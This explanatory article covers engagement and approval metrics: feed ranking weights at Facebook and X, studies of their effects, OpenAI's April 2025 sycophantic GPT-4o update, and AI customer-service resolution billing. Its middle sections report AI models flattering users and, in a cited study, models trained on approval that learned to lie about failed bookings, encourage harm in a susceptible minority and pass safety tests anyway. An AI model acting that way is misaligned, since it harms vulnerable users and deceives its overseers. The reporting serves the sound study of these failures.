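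After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The unchanged activity is less surprising given how rare the reaction was. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have totaled only about 3% of the points from likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on bad posts. Facebook can't expect every fix to leave activity unchanged, and comments in particular are too important to its score to discard.

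Around the same time, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments when ranking posts. Until then, a comment of "yes" or a full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people had used such comments to push posts up the feed. Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, said that Facebook was still working to learn which content creates negative experiences, and that it reduces the distribution of posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions.

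### X's weights multiply predictions

Twitter, which became X in 2023, published its ranking formula that spring. For each post, a model predicts how likely a particular viewer is to take each of several actions. The ranking system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is a proxy made entirely of predictions. The current version makes about sixty predictions per post. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X published the source code of a rebuilt system in May 2026 without the weights and added them in August.

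| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The 2023 figures for likes and replies come from *Engagement Weight Calculator*, and the one for reports comes from *X just open sourced its algorithm*. For 2026, two separate readings of X's repository, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), give the same numbers, but outsiders can't confirm that the live site uses them. Platforms also change their weights often. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that Twitter kept the 2023 weights out of the main code because it adjusted them so frequently.

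The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this viewer will react to the post in that way. The chance of a report is usually tiny. If it is one in 100,000, it takes 0.002 off the score, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05. Many users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, but the formula doesn't count reports or likes. When somebody does report the post, nothing subtracts 234 from its score for everyone else. The report can affect later rankings through what the model learns from it, or through moderation, but the published weights don't determine how much.

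According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens, so they don't directly show what X values, either. Sharing a post by copying its link has a weight of 20, forty times that of a like, partly because people rarely do it. Without a large weight, a rare action would hardly affect the score. The fall in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 therefore doesn't prove that X cares less about replies. If the new model predicts higher reply probabilities than the old one did, replies could contribute as much as before.

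The ratio of two weights determines how much a change in one predicted probability affects the score relative to an equal change in another. Under the 2026 weights, raising the predicted chance of a reply by one percentage point adds as much to the score as raising the predicted chance of a like by ten percentage points.

Suppose that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a pleasant post and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an infuriating post, the chances are 2% and 5%. (These probabilities are invented.)

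- Pleasant post: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10
- Infuriating post: 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.26

Under the 2023 weights, the infuriating post would score about 0.69 and the pleasant one about 0.19, even though the viewer is five times as likely to like the pleasant one. The pleasant post would rank first only if the reply weight were below 1.

Negative feedback could also reverse the order. The weight on "not interested" is −43.2, so the infuriating post would rank lower if the viewer had more than about a 0.4% greater chance of clicking that button on it. Narayanan welcomed the large weight on negative feedback in 2023 because it lets people improve their feeds by telling the system what they don't want. But an annoyed user may well write a reply instead of clicking the button.

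### What Twitter's ranking did to the feed

Milli and colleagues' February 2023 audit of 806 Twitter users' feeds also measured how engagement ranking affected the mood of the feed. Participants rated tweets from the ranked feed and a newest-first feed in random order, so they couldn't favour one feed. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow.

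Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that shift would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27, and political tweets from the engagement feed left them with a worse view of the other side.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated tweets in the engagement feed 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the newest-first list, but rated political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. A company that surveyed users about all tweets together would have seen the slight overall improvement and missed the failure on politics.

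Readers reported more of all four emotions measured with the engagement feed: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that good moods bring people back. The increase in happiness makes it harder to call the feed simply unpleasant, although on politics it was mostly angrier.

The audit covers only one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Because Twitter's formula combined about ten kinds of engagement, the audit also can't show which of them was responsible. A bad feeling about a tweet may not last, either. The audit cites an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on users' hostility to the other side. However, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports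 an experiment that randomly assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative.

### Replies and the mutual-follow change

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked more closely at replies. In September and October 2024, they collected feeds from 715 American users of X, who also completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then correlate the order in which a person ranked the values with the order in which they appeared in posts, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

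Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones that X's algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15, so the algorithm favoured posts that suited people less.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
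| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to argue with posts that clash with their values, and the algorithm, which gives replies a lot of weight, then shows them more such posts. A second sample showed the same gap between the parties, although there the algorithm's choices slightly matched Republicans' values.

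The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had only 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers say the loop still needs a causal test. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the institute that partly funded the work, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that, since people's likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, agree with their values. A post that clashes with someone's values also isn't necessarily unwanted, since someone who values caring may want to read about cruelty in order to oppose it.

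X has partly confirmed the mechanism. Responding to the study in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger), and that X knew angry replies were causing it. In July 2026, X therefore gave the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

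The published code adds 15 to the reply weight rather than multiplying the weight by 15. For an original post whose author and viewer follow each other, this raises the weight from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase. Bier's "15x" is most likely a loose description of this +15, though X could have used a different setting in July. The bonus applies only to the reply term, so a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer gains little.

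Suppose that the pleasant post in the worked example comes from a friend and the infuriating one from a stranger. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so the infuriating post scores 0.195. Without the bonus, the friend's post scores 0.10 and ranks below the stranger's, but the bonus raises its score to 0.05 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.25, which puts it first.

X still doesn't distinguish a friendly reply from an angry one. It relies on friends being nicer to each other than strangers are, much as Facebook did when it counted interactions between strangers at 0.3. If the infuriating post came from a friend, the bonus would raise its score from 0.26 to 1.01. Bier gave no data or definition of ragebait, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The study's data come from 2024, so they can't show whether the change worked.

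### Ranking by what users say they want

The obvious alternative is to rank posts by stated preference. Milli and colleagues simulated this using the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. Besides the drop in anger and hostility noted above, this feed had less sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement feed.

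But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Compared with the engagement feed, it did not significantly change how participants felt about either side. People asked what they want to see may sincerely choose a feed that attacks only the other side.

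This problem may be smaller on a real platform. The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, and the engagement-based ranking had selected about half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. In the simulation, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The change is small, but it adds the judgement that hostility is bad even when users don't object to it.

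Users may also click less on what they say they want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people wanted at the time with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt better off with the second kind and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. If that holds outside an experiment, early clicks would mislead a platform, just as early activity could have misled Facebook about its quality terms.

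Asking about every post is impractical, which is why YouTube trains models to predict survey answers. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ask people about their values instead. Users set a weight for each of the same 19 values, a language model scores posts for them, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum. The resulting order was almost unrelated to the engagement order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell which version of their own feed followed their chosen values, but this was harder when they adjusted several values at once. This limits user control, since people can't correct weights whose effects they can't see. The experiments also don't show that people would be better off using such a feed for months.

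*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* suggests that people don't want news feeds to ignore engagement altogether. Its 20 participants, all young adults, built a feed for an imaginary person and balanced accuracy and diversity against what that person would find entertaining. They may have given accuracy and diversity more weight than they would in their own feeds.

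### Limiting extreme users

A platform can also leave users' preferences alone and reduce the influence of its most extreme accounts. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 users saw one of three feeds, assigned at random:

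- an engagement ranking like those on large platforms;
- a newest-first feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which demoted people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

Compared with a newest-first feed, the engagement feed showed up to 79% more moral outrage after the election and up to 57% more political content, according to a summary of the paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Emotional, moral and group-against-group content overall was 5% higher before the election and 23% higher after it. The diversified feed had about 6 to 7% less of this content than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

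The reduction is modest, and Bluesky's users lean left. The result is also weak evidence of how much engagement a platform would have to give up, because the engagement ranking didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, even though it was designed to show posts that would attract engagement. X's own algorithm did increase engagement in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, so replacing it might reduce engagement more than replacing the researchers' version did on Bluesky.

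*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, with a control group that kept the platforms' default rankings. The study recruited 9,386 social media users between July and October 2024. One alternative recommended posts that a language model had classified as challenging political stereotypes. The researchers report less polarisation without a loss of engagement.

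## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: when user approval was added to the reward

Rewarding a chatbot for user approval can change what its answers say, because it writes them itself rather than choosing among existing posts as a social feed does. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users too much.

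Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means that a chatbot agrees with, flatters or validates users to excess. Sycophancy can concern facts, as when a chatbot accepts that Nice is the capital of France, or it can concern the person. In an example from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user writes that they think they did something wrong. The chatbot contradicts them but tells them what they hoped to hear, that they did what was right for them.

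Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists answers that users of the April update reported. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

### How the reward changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals. These reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

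The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each of these changes had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's post doesn't identify that signal or give any weights.

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model, so it is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 10 points. The thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 6 points, and a change to memory favours it by another 5. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but the two together put the flattering answer ahead by 1. (These numbers are invented.)

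The reward may not explain all of the flattery. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message, or system prompt, is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

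### The checks before launch

The offline tests ran the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already included an instruction to avoid it. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the launch process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

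The safety tests that could block a launch looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users and for bad answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide or health. A user who asks about a poor business plan isn't malicious, and praising the plan reveals nothing dangerous. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but mainly to track its progress.

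The small number of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But it had just added thumbs ratings to the training reward, so the test partly checked whether training had raised the ratings it was meant to raise. If people approve of flattery, both the reward and the test are biased toward it.

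Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to change the average noticeably even if the new model harmed them seriously.

Finally, expert testers talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective warnings justified holding back an update with good metrics. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

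### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Staff narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and released one called HH internally. On several points, the employees said more than the company did.

| | OpenAI's statements | Employees' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily (four employees) |
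| Expert testers | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off (one member) and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy (three employees) |
| Growth | The company aims for "healthy engagement" | In October 2025, a "Code Orange" message linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year (four employees) |

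The accounts of the expert testing are hard to reconcile, unless the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but left it out of their formal findings. If the three employees are right, OpenAI's specialists had named the problem before the launch, and a better test would have helped only if its result could take priority over the A/B results.

The rollback was also only partial. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained publicly that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

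### Daily return as a target

HH did better on both thumbs-up ratings and return visits, though a company might hope that return visits, which take longer to observe, would expose flattery that people soon tire of. OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people also return to a chatbot because it praises them or because they have come to depend on it, and a count of daily users doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

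OpenAI and researchers at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people might use a chatbot more, but the finding is a good reason not to treat higher use as proof of benefit.

The 5% goal doesn't show that OpenAI trained any model on return visits, since a company can also gain daily users by fixing faults or adding useful features. But repeated launch decisions can still put optimisation pressure on return visits, as with the purchasing assistant's checkout ratings.

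### Which Goodhart variants fit

Causal Goodhart fits this case best. A thumbs-up was informative because users tended to give one to helpful answers. Once training rewarded answers that got a thumbs-up, the model could get more thumbs-ups by praising users, without being more helpful.

Extremal Goodhart is also possible. A little extra warmth may have improved the answers, and the harm may have started only when the model became much warmer than earlier versions. OpenAI could test this by training otherwise identical models with different weights on the thumbs signal and measuring how well each one served users. Neither of its two posts on the incident includes such a comparison.

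OpenAI picked HH from several candidates, so part of its lead was presumably luck, which is a regressional error. Luck could explain why a model was less popular than its test results suggested, but not why HH flattered people.

The case for adversarial Goodhart is weak. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters suggest that users pressed the button to steer the training. Training can also produce flattery without any strategy on the model's part, although Georgetown Law describes the incident as the AI exploiting its feedback mechanism.

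### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested what training on approval can do. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama model. In each round, the model answered simulated users, another language model supplied the users' feedback, and training made well-received answers more likely. They tested it in therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions.

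Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In the therapy setting, the assistant learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users said they were tempted.

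In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, of whom as few as 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The model still learned to harmfully encourage that 2%, while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which suggested that the 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions didn't say that users were gullible.

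A hypothetical example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose most users score a frank answer at 0.5 and an encouraging one at −1, while the susceptible 2% score the frank answer at −0.5 and the encouraging one at 1.

| The model's behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 0.48 |
| Encouraging with everyone | −0.96 |
| Encouraging only with the susceptible 2% | 0.51 |

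A model that can tell users apart can raise its reward by targeting the minority who prefer less frank answers, without the majority noticing. If it couldn't tell them apart, the majority's ratings would keep it frank. A model has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, because it usually has no information about them, whereas a chatbot with memory has a lot of information about its users. OpenAI says that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory does so in general.

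The behaviour was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the test scores, which would have falsely reassured a developer. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

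The main weakness is that the researchers decided which answers the simulated users would reward. The experiment therefore shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many real people give it. The harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

### How people rate agreeable advice

Before studying real people, Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from GPT-4o's generation. Among replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

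They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be agreeable or critical. The table gives the effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

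| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the agreeable chatbot higher on quality and trust and were more inclined to use it again, much as HH won its A/B test. Ratings were a worse proxy here than in Liang and colleagues' shopping study, where the two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost equal. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the chatbot, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

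It is less certain whether the agreeable chatbot harmed people in the experiment on real conflicts. Nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been right and might have had no reason to apologise. The study also had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral answers as agreement. It therefore measured the difference between support and criticism, and part of that difference could come from critical answers making people too hard on themselves. All the outcomes in the table are judgements or intentions that participants reported soon after one exchange. Data on how their friendships and family relationships fared afterwards would be better evidence.

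### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and announce even subtle updates, including their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Its most important promise was to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits, even when A/B tests look good. That policy allows OpenAI to stop a release based on evidence other than approval metrics, such as the judgment of expert testers, who had no power to block the April update.

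OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether this would help depends on how the company measures long-term satisfaction. Measuring it by return visits, for example, would have favoured HH.

Georgetown Law noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. An MIT lab also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises,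 but still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

These tests cover mental health, so they provide little evidence about whether GPT-5 still praises bad business plans. Cheng and colleagues published their results in March 2026, but they tested the older generation of models, so their results don't measure how newer ones behave.

### The case for warmth

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Their complaint is reasonable, since a recently bereaved person may want comfort more than an assessment, and adults can decide for themselves what tone they like. OpenAI made a related point after the April incident, saying that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It later let users choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly".

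Warmth and agreement can have different effects, however. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. The verdict affected whether people thought they were right and how they rated the quality of the answer, while a warm, human tone had no significant effect on either. At least in that experiment, people were rewarding the agreement, so a company could probably offer a warm chatbot that still tells users when they are wrong.

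Participants often called the agreeable chatbots objective, fair or honest. They thought they were getting an impartial opinion, so it is hard to treat their high ratings as an informed choice of flattery. A personality setting is better evidence of what users want than a thumbs-up because users choose it deliberately, but someone who selects "friendly" hasn't asked to be told that a bad plan is good.

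### Would narrower tasks and simpler metrics help?

The economist Daron Acemoglu blames faults like these on how AI companies train their models. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) responds mainly to incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, but also lists sycophancy as a result of the same practice. Companies use reinforcement learning to push a general model towards imperfect metrics, including user approval, engagement and task completion. Each round of training changes the whole model, so learning to score well in one area may distort its behaviour in others. Acemoglu calls the result "distorted intelligence" and recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to defined areas such as legal work.

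The April update partly supports Acemoglu. It changed the default model for every use at once, so a signal that may have worked well for recipes also shaped conversations about medication. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A company that had to define and test each area of use would have found it harder to overlook this one. Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often spread to others. But OpenAI attributes the problem to a shift in the balance between reward signals, which could happen in a specialised model too, and Acemoglu himself says that he only suspects the distortion and that nobody can yet confirm it.

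His advice on metrics fits this case less well. A thumbs-up is about as simple as a metric gets, and a model can easily game it with flattery. OpenAI said the older mixture of signals, which was presumably more complicated, had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened its main component. Being hard to game matters much more than being simple, and a simple metric isn't always hard to game.

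Narrowing the task doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The simulated booking assistant had one small job and still learned to lie, because its reward was the user's approval. But a narrow task can produce a result that someone can check. A travel company can look up whether a booking exists and reward the assistant if it does. No similar record exists for advice about a quarrel with a sister, so a company would have to follow up with users weeks later or rely on expert judgement.

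In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Joshua Gans objects to confining AI at all. He argues that people always choose the objective a model learns from, and that restricting AI to safe areas would stop users and start-ups from discovering what it is good for. He would rather deal with faults as they appear. This approach worked fairly well for HH, whose flattery was so obvious that users complained within hours and OpenAI removed the model within days. It worked less well for GG, which remained the default after the rollback even though it was sycophantic enough for Altman to complain about it. A model that flattered only the most susceptible 2% of its users might draw hardly any complaints.

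## Customer service agents judged by resolved conversations

Customer service looks like one of those narrower tasks with a result that someone can check, since a refund either reaches the customer's account or doesn't. But companies that sell AI support agents mostly measure the conversation instead. They use four numbers:

- the resolution rate, which is the share of conversations that the AI finishes without human staff;
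- the deflection rate, which is the share of contacts that never reach staff;
- handling time;
- satisfaction scores from surveys.

The goal is to solve the customer's problem and keep it solved. Deflection is the worst measure of this, because it counts a customer who gives up as a success. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia* acknowledges that deflection doesn't truly reflect whether anyone solved the problem, and Zendesk's *Ticket deflection vs. resolution* warns that it can make support look efficient while people still need to get in touch again. A short handling time can mean a quick answer or a customer who quickly lost patience. Surveys miss most people who leave annoyed, and they can reward a pleasant manner, much as thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery in ChatGPT. The remaining measure is the resolution rate, which several vendors now charge by.

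### When silence counts as a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "that helped". It is "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges the same for both. According to its help page, a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an assumed resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

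Intercom has some protections against billing for unresolved conversations. It doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a question rather than an answer, and it removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. If the customer telephones instead, the conversation would still count as resolved. Intercom normally doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person. But if the business has set Fin to collect details before a handover, and the customer asks for a person and then stops replying, Intercom bills the conversation as resolved.

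HubSpot, which sells marketing and support software, has a stricter time requirement. According to its *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation is resolved if the agent shared a source or performed an action and the customer triggered no handover within 72 hours of their last message. HubSpot is looser about what happens afterwards, since later complaints or requests for a person don't change the status. An employee who notices the agent struggling and takes over doesn't affect the result either, because only a handover that the customer starts counts against the agent. Smaller vendors have similar rules. SparrowDesk, for example, waits 24 hours and bills for the conversation whether the customer says thanks or doesn't reply.

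Since May 2026, Zendesk has waited 72 hours and then used a language model to check the conversation for whether the agent satisfied the request. If the resolution passes this check, Zendesk labels it "verified" and bills for it. Otherwise, it is "contained" and free. Under Zendesk's earlier rules, certain automatic email replies counted as resolutions if nobody answered them for 72 hours.

There is a good case for charging this way. HubSpot used to charge $1.00 per conversation regardless of the outcome. It now charges $0.50 per resolved conversation, so it earns nothing when a customer asks for a person. Sierra, another vendor, argues in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that such pricing aligns the vendor's incentives with the client's, and it agrees the criteria for each outcome with the client in advance. There is also some reason to count silence as a resolution, since many people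 who get a good answer close the window without saying thank you.

### A thousand conversations

In a hypothetical example, a shop's AI agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 600 of them, the customer confirms that the agent solved the problem. Another 200 customers stop replying after the agent answers, and half of them had their problem solved. The agent passes the remaining 200 conversations to staff. It solved the problem in 70% of all conversations, but the measured resolution rate is 80% if silence counts as a resolution and 60% if only confirmed cases count.

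The shop then moves the "talk to a person" button behind two menus, and 120 customers who would have reached staff give up instead.

| | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed solved | 600 | 600 |
| Silent, solved | 100 | 100 |
| Silent, unsolved | 100 | 220 |
| Passed to staff | 200 | 80 |
| Measured resolution rate | 80% | 92% |
| True resolution rate | 70% | 70% |
| Bill at $0.99 per resolution | $792 | $911 |
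| Customers helped by the AI or by staff | 900 | 780 |

The agent is no better than before, and 120 fewer customers get help, assuming staff solve every case they receive. This is metric manipulation, but it can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a product team could test several positions for the button and keep the one with the highest resolution rate. The shop may not object, because it pays the vendor $119 more but no longer pays staff to handle 120 conversations. It would lose sales later if those customers shopped elsewhere.

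A shop that looks at confirmed and assumed resolutions separately has a decent chance of noticing the problem. Intercom's reports give a rate for each. In the example, the confirmed rate stays at 60% while the assumed rate rises from 20% to 32%, so the whole increase comes from customers who stopped replying. Better help articles could also produce this pattern, but it is a reason to read some of the conversations.

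*Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, describes one business's check of four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and received credit for resolving 16. By the business's count, it had not solved 9 of those, which makes its resolution rate 17.5% (7 of 40) instead of the reported 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) Sixteen tickets from one dissatisfied business can't show how common the error is. The business complained that Fin got credit even when an employee had replied after it. Intercom's current rules still allow this if the customer hadn't asked for more help.

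A resolution rate can also rise because the vendor redefines it. In *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), Zendesk tells clients that their automated resolution rate may go up because it now includes contained conversations as well as verified ones. If Zendesk's model judged every conversation in the example correctly, the shop's rate would have been 70% under the old formula and 80% under the new one. The bill wouldn't change, because Zendesk still charges only for verified resolutions. A manager who compared this year's rate with last year's might mistake the change in formula for better performance, although Zendesk says it is recalculating up to two years of old data to match.

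### Klarna's support assistant

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced unusually specific first-month results for a support assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting the partnership, gives the claimed figures. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's support chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction was on par with that for human agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement in profit that year.

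Klarna looked at repeat inquiries as well as deflection, and repeat inquiries are a much better sign of whether an answer worked. But the comparison with staff may be unfair. If the assistant handles simple questions and people handle disputed payments, the assistant will be faster and see fewer repeat inquiries even if it is no better at any given question. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that many of Klarna's questions were repetitive and fairly simple.

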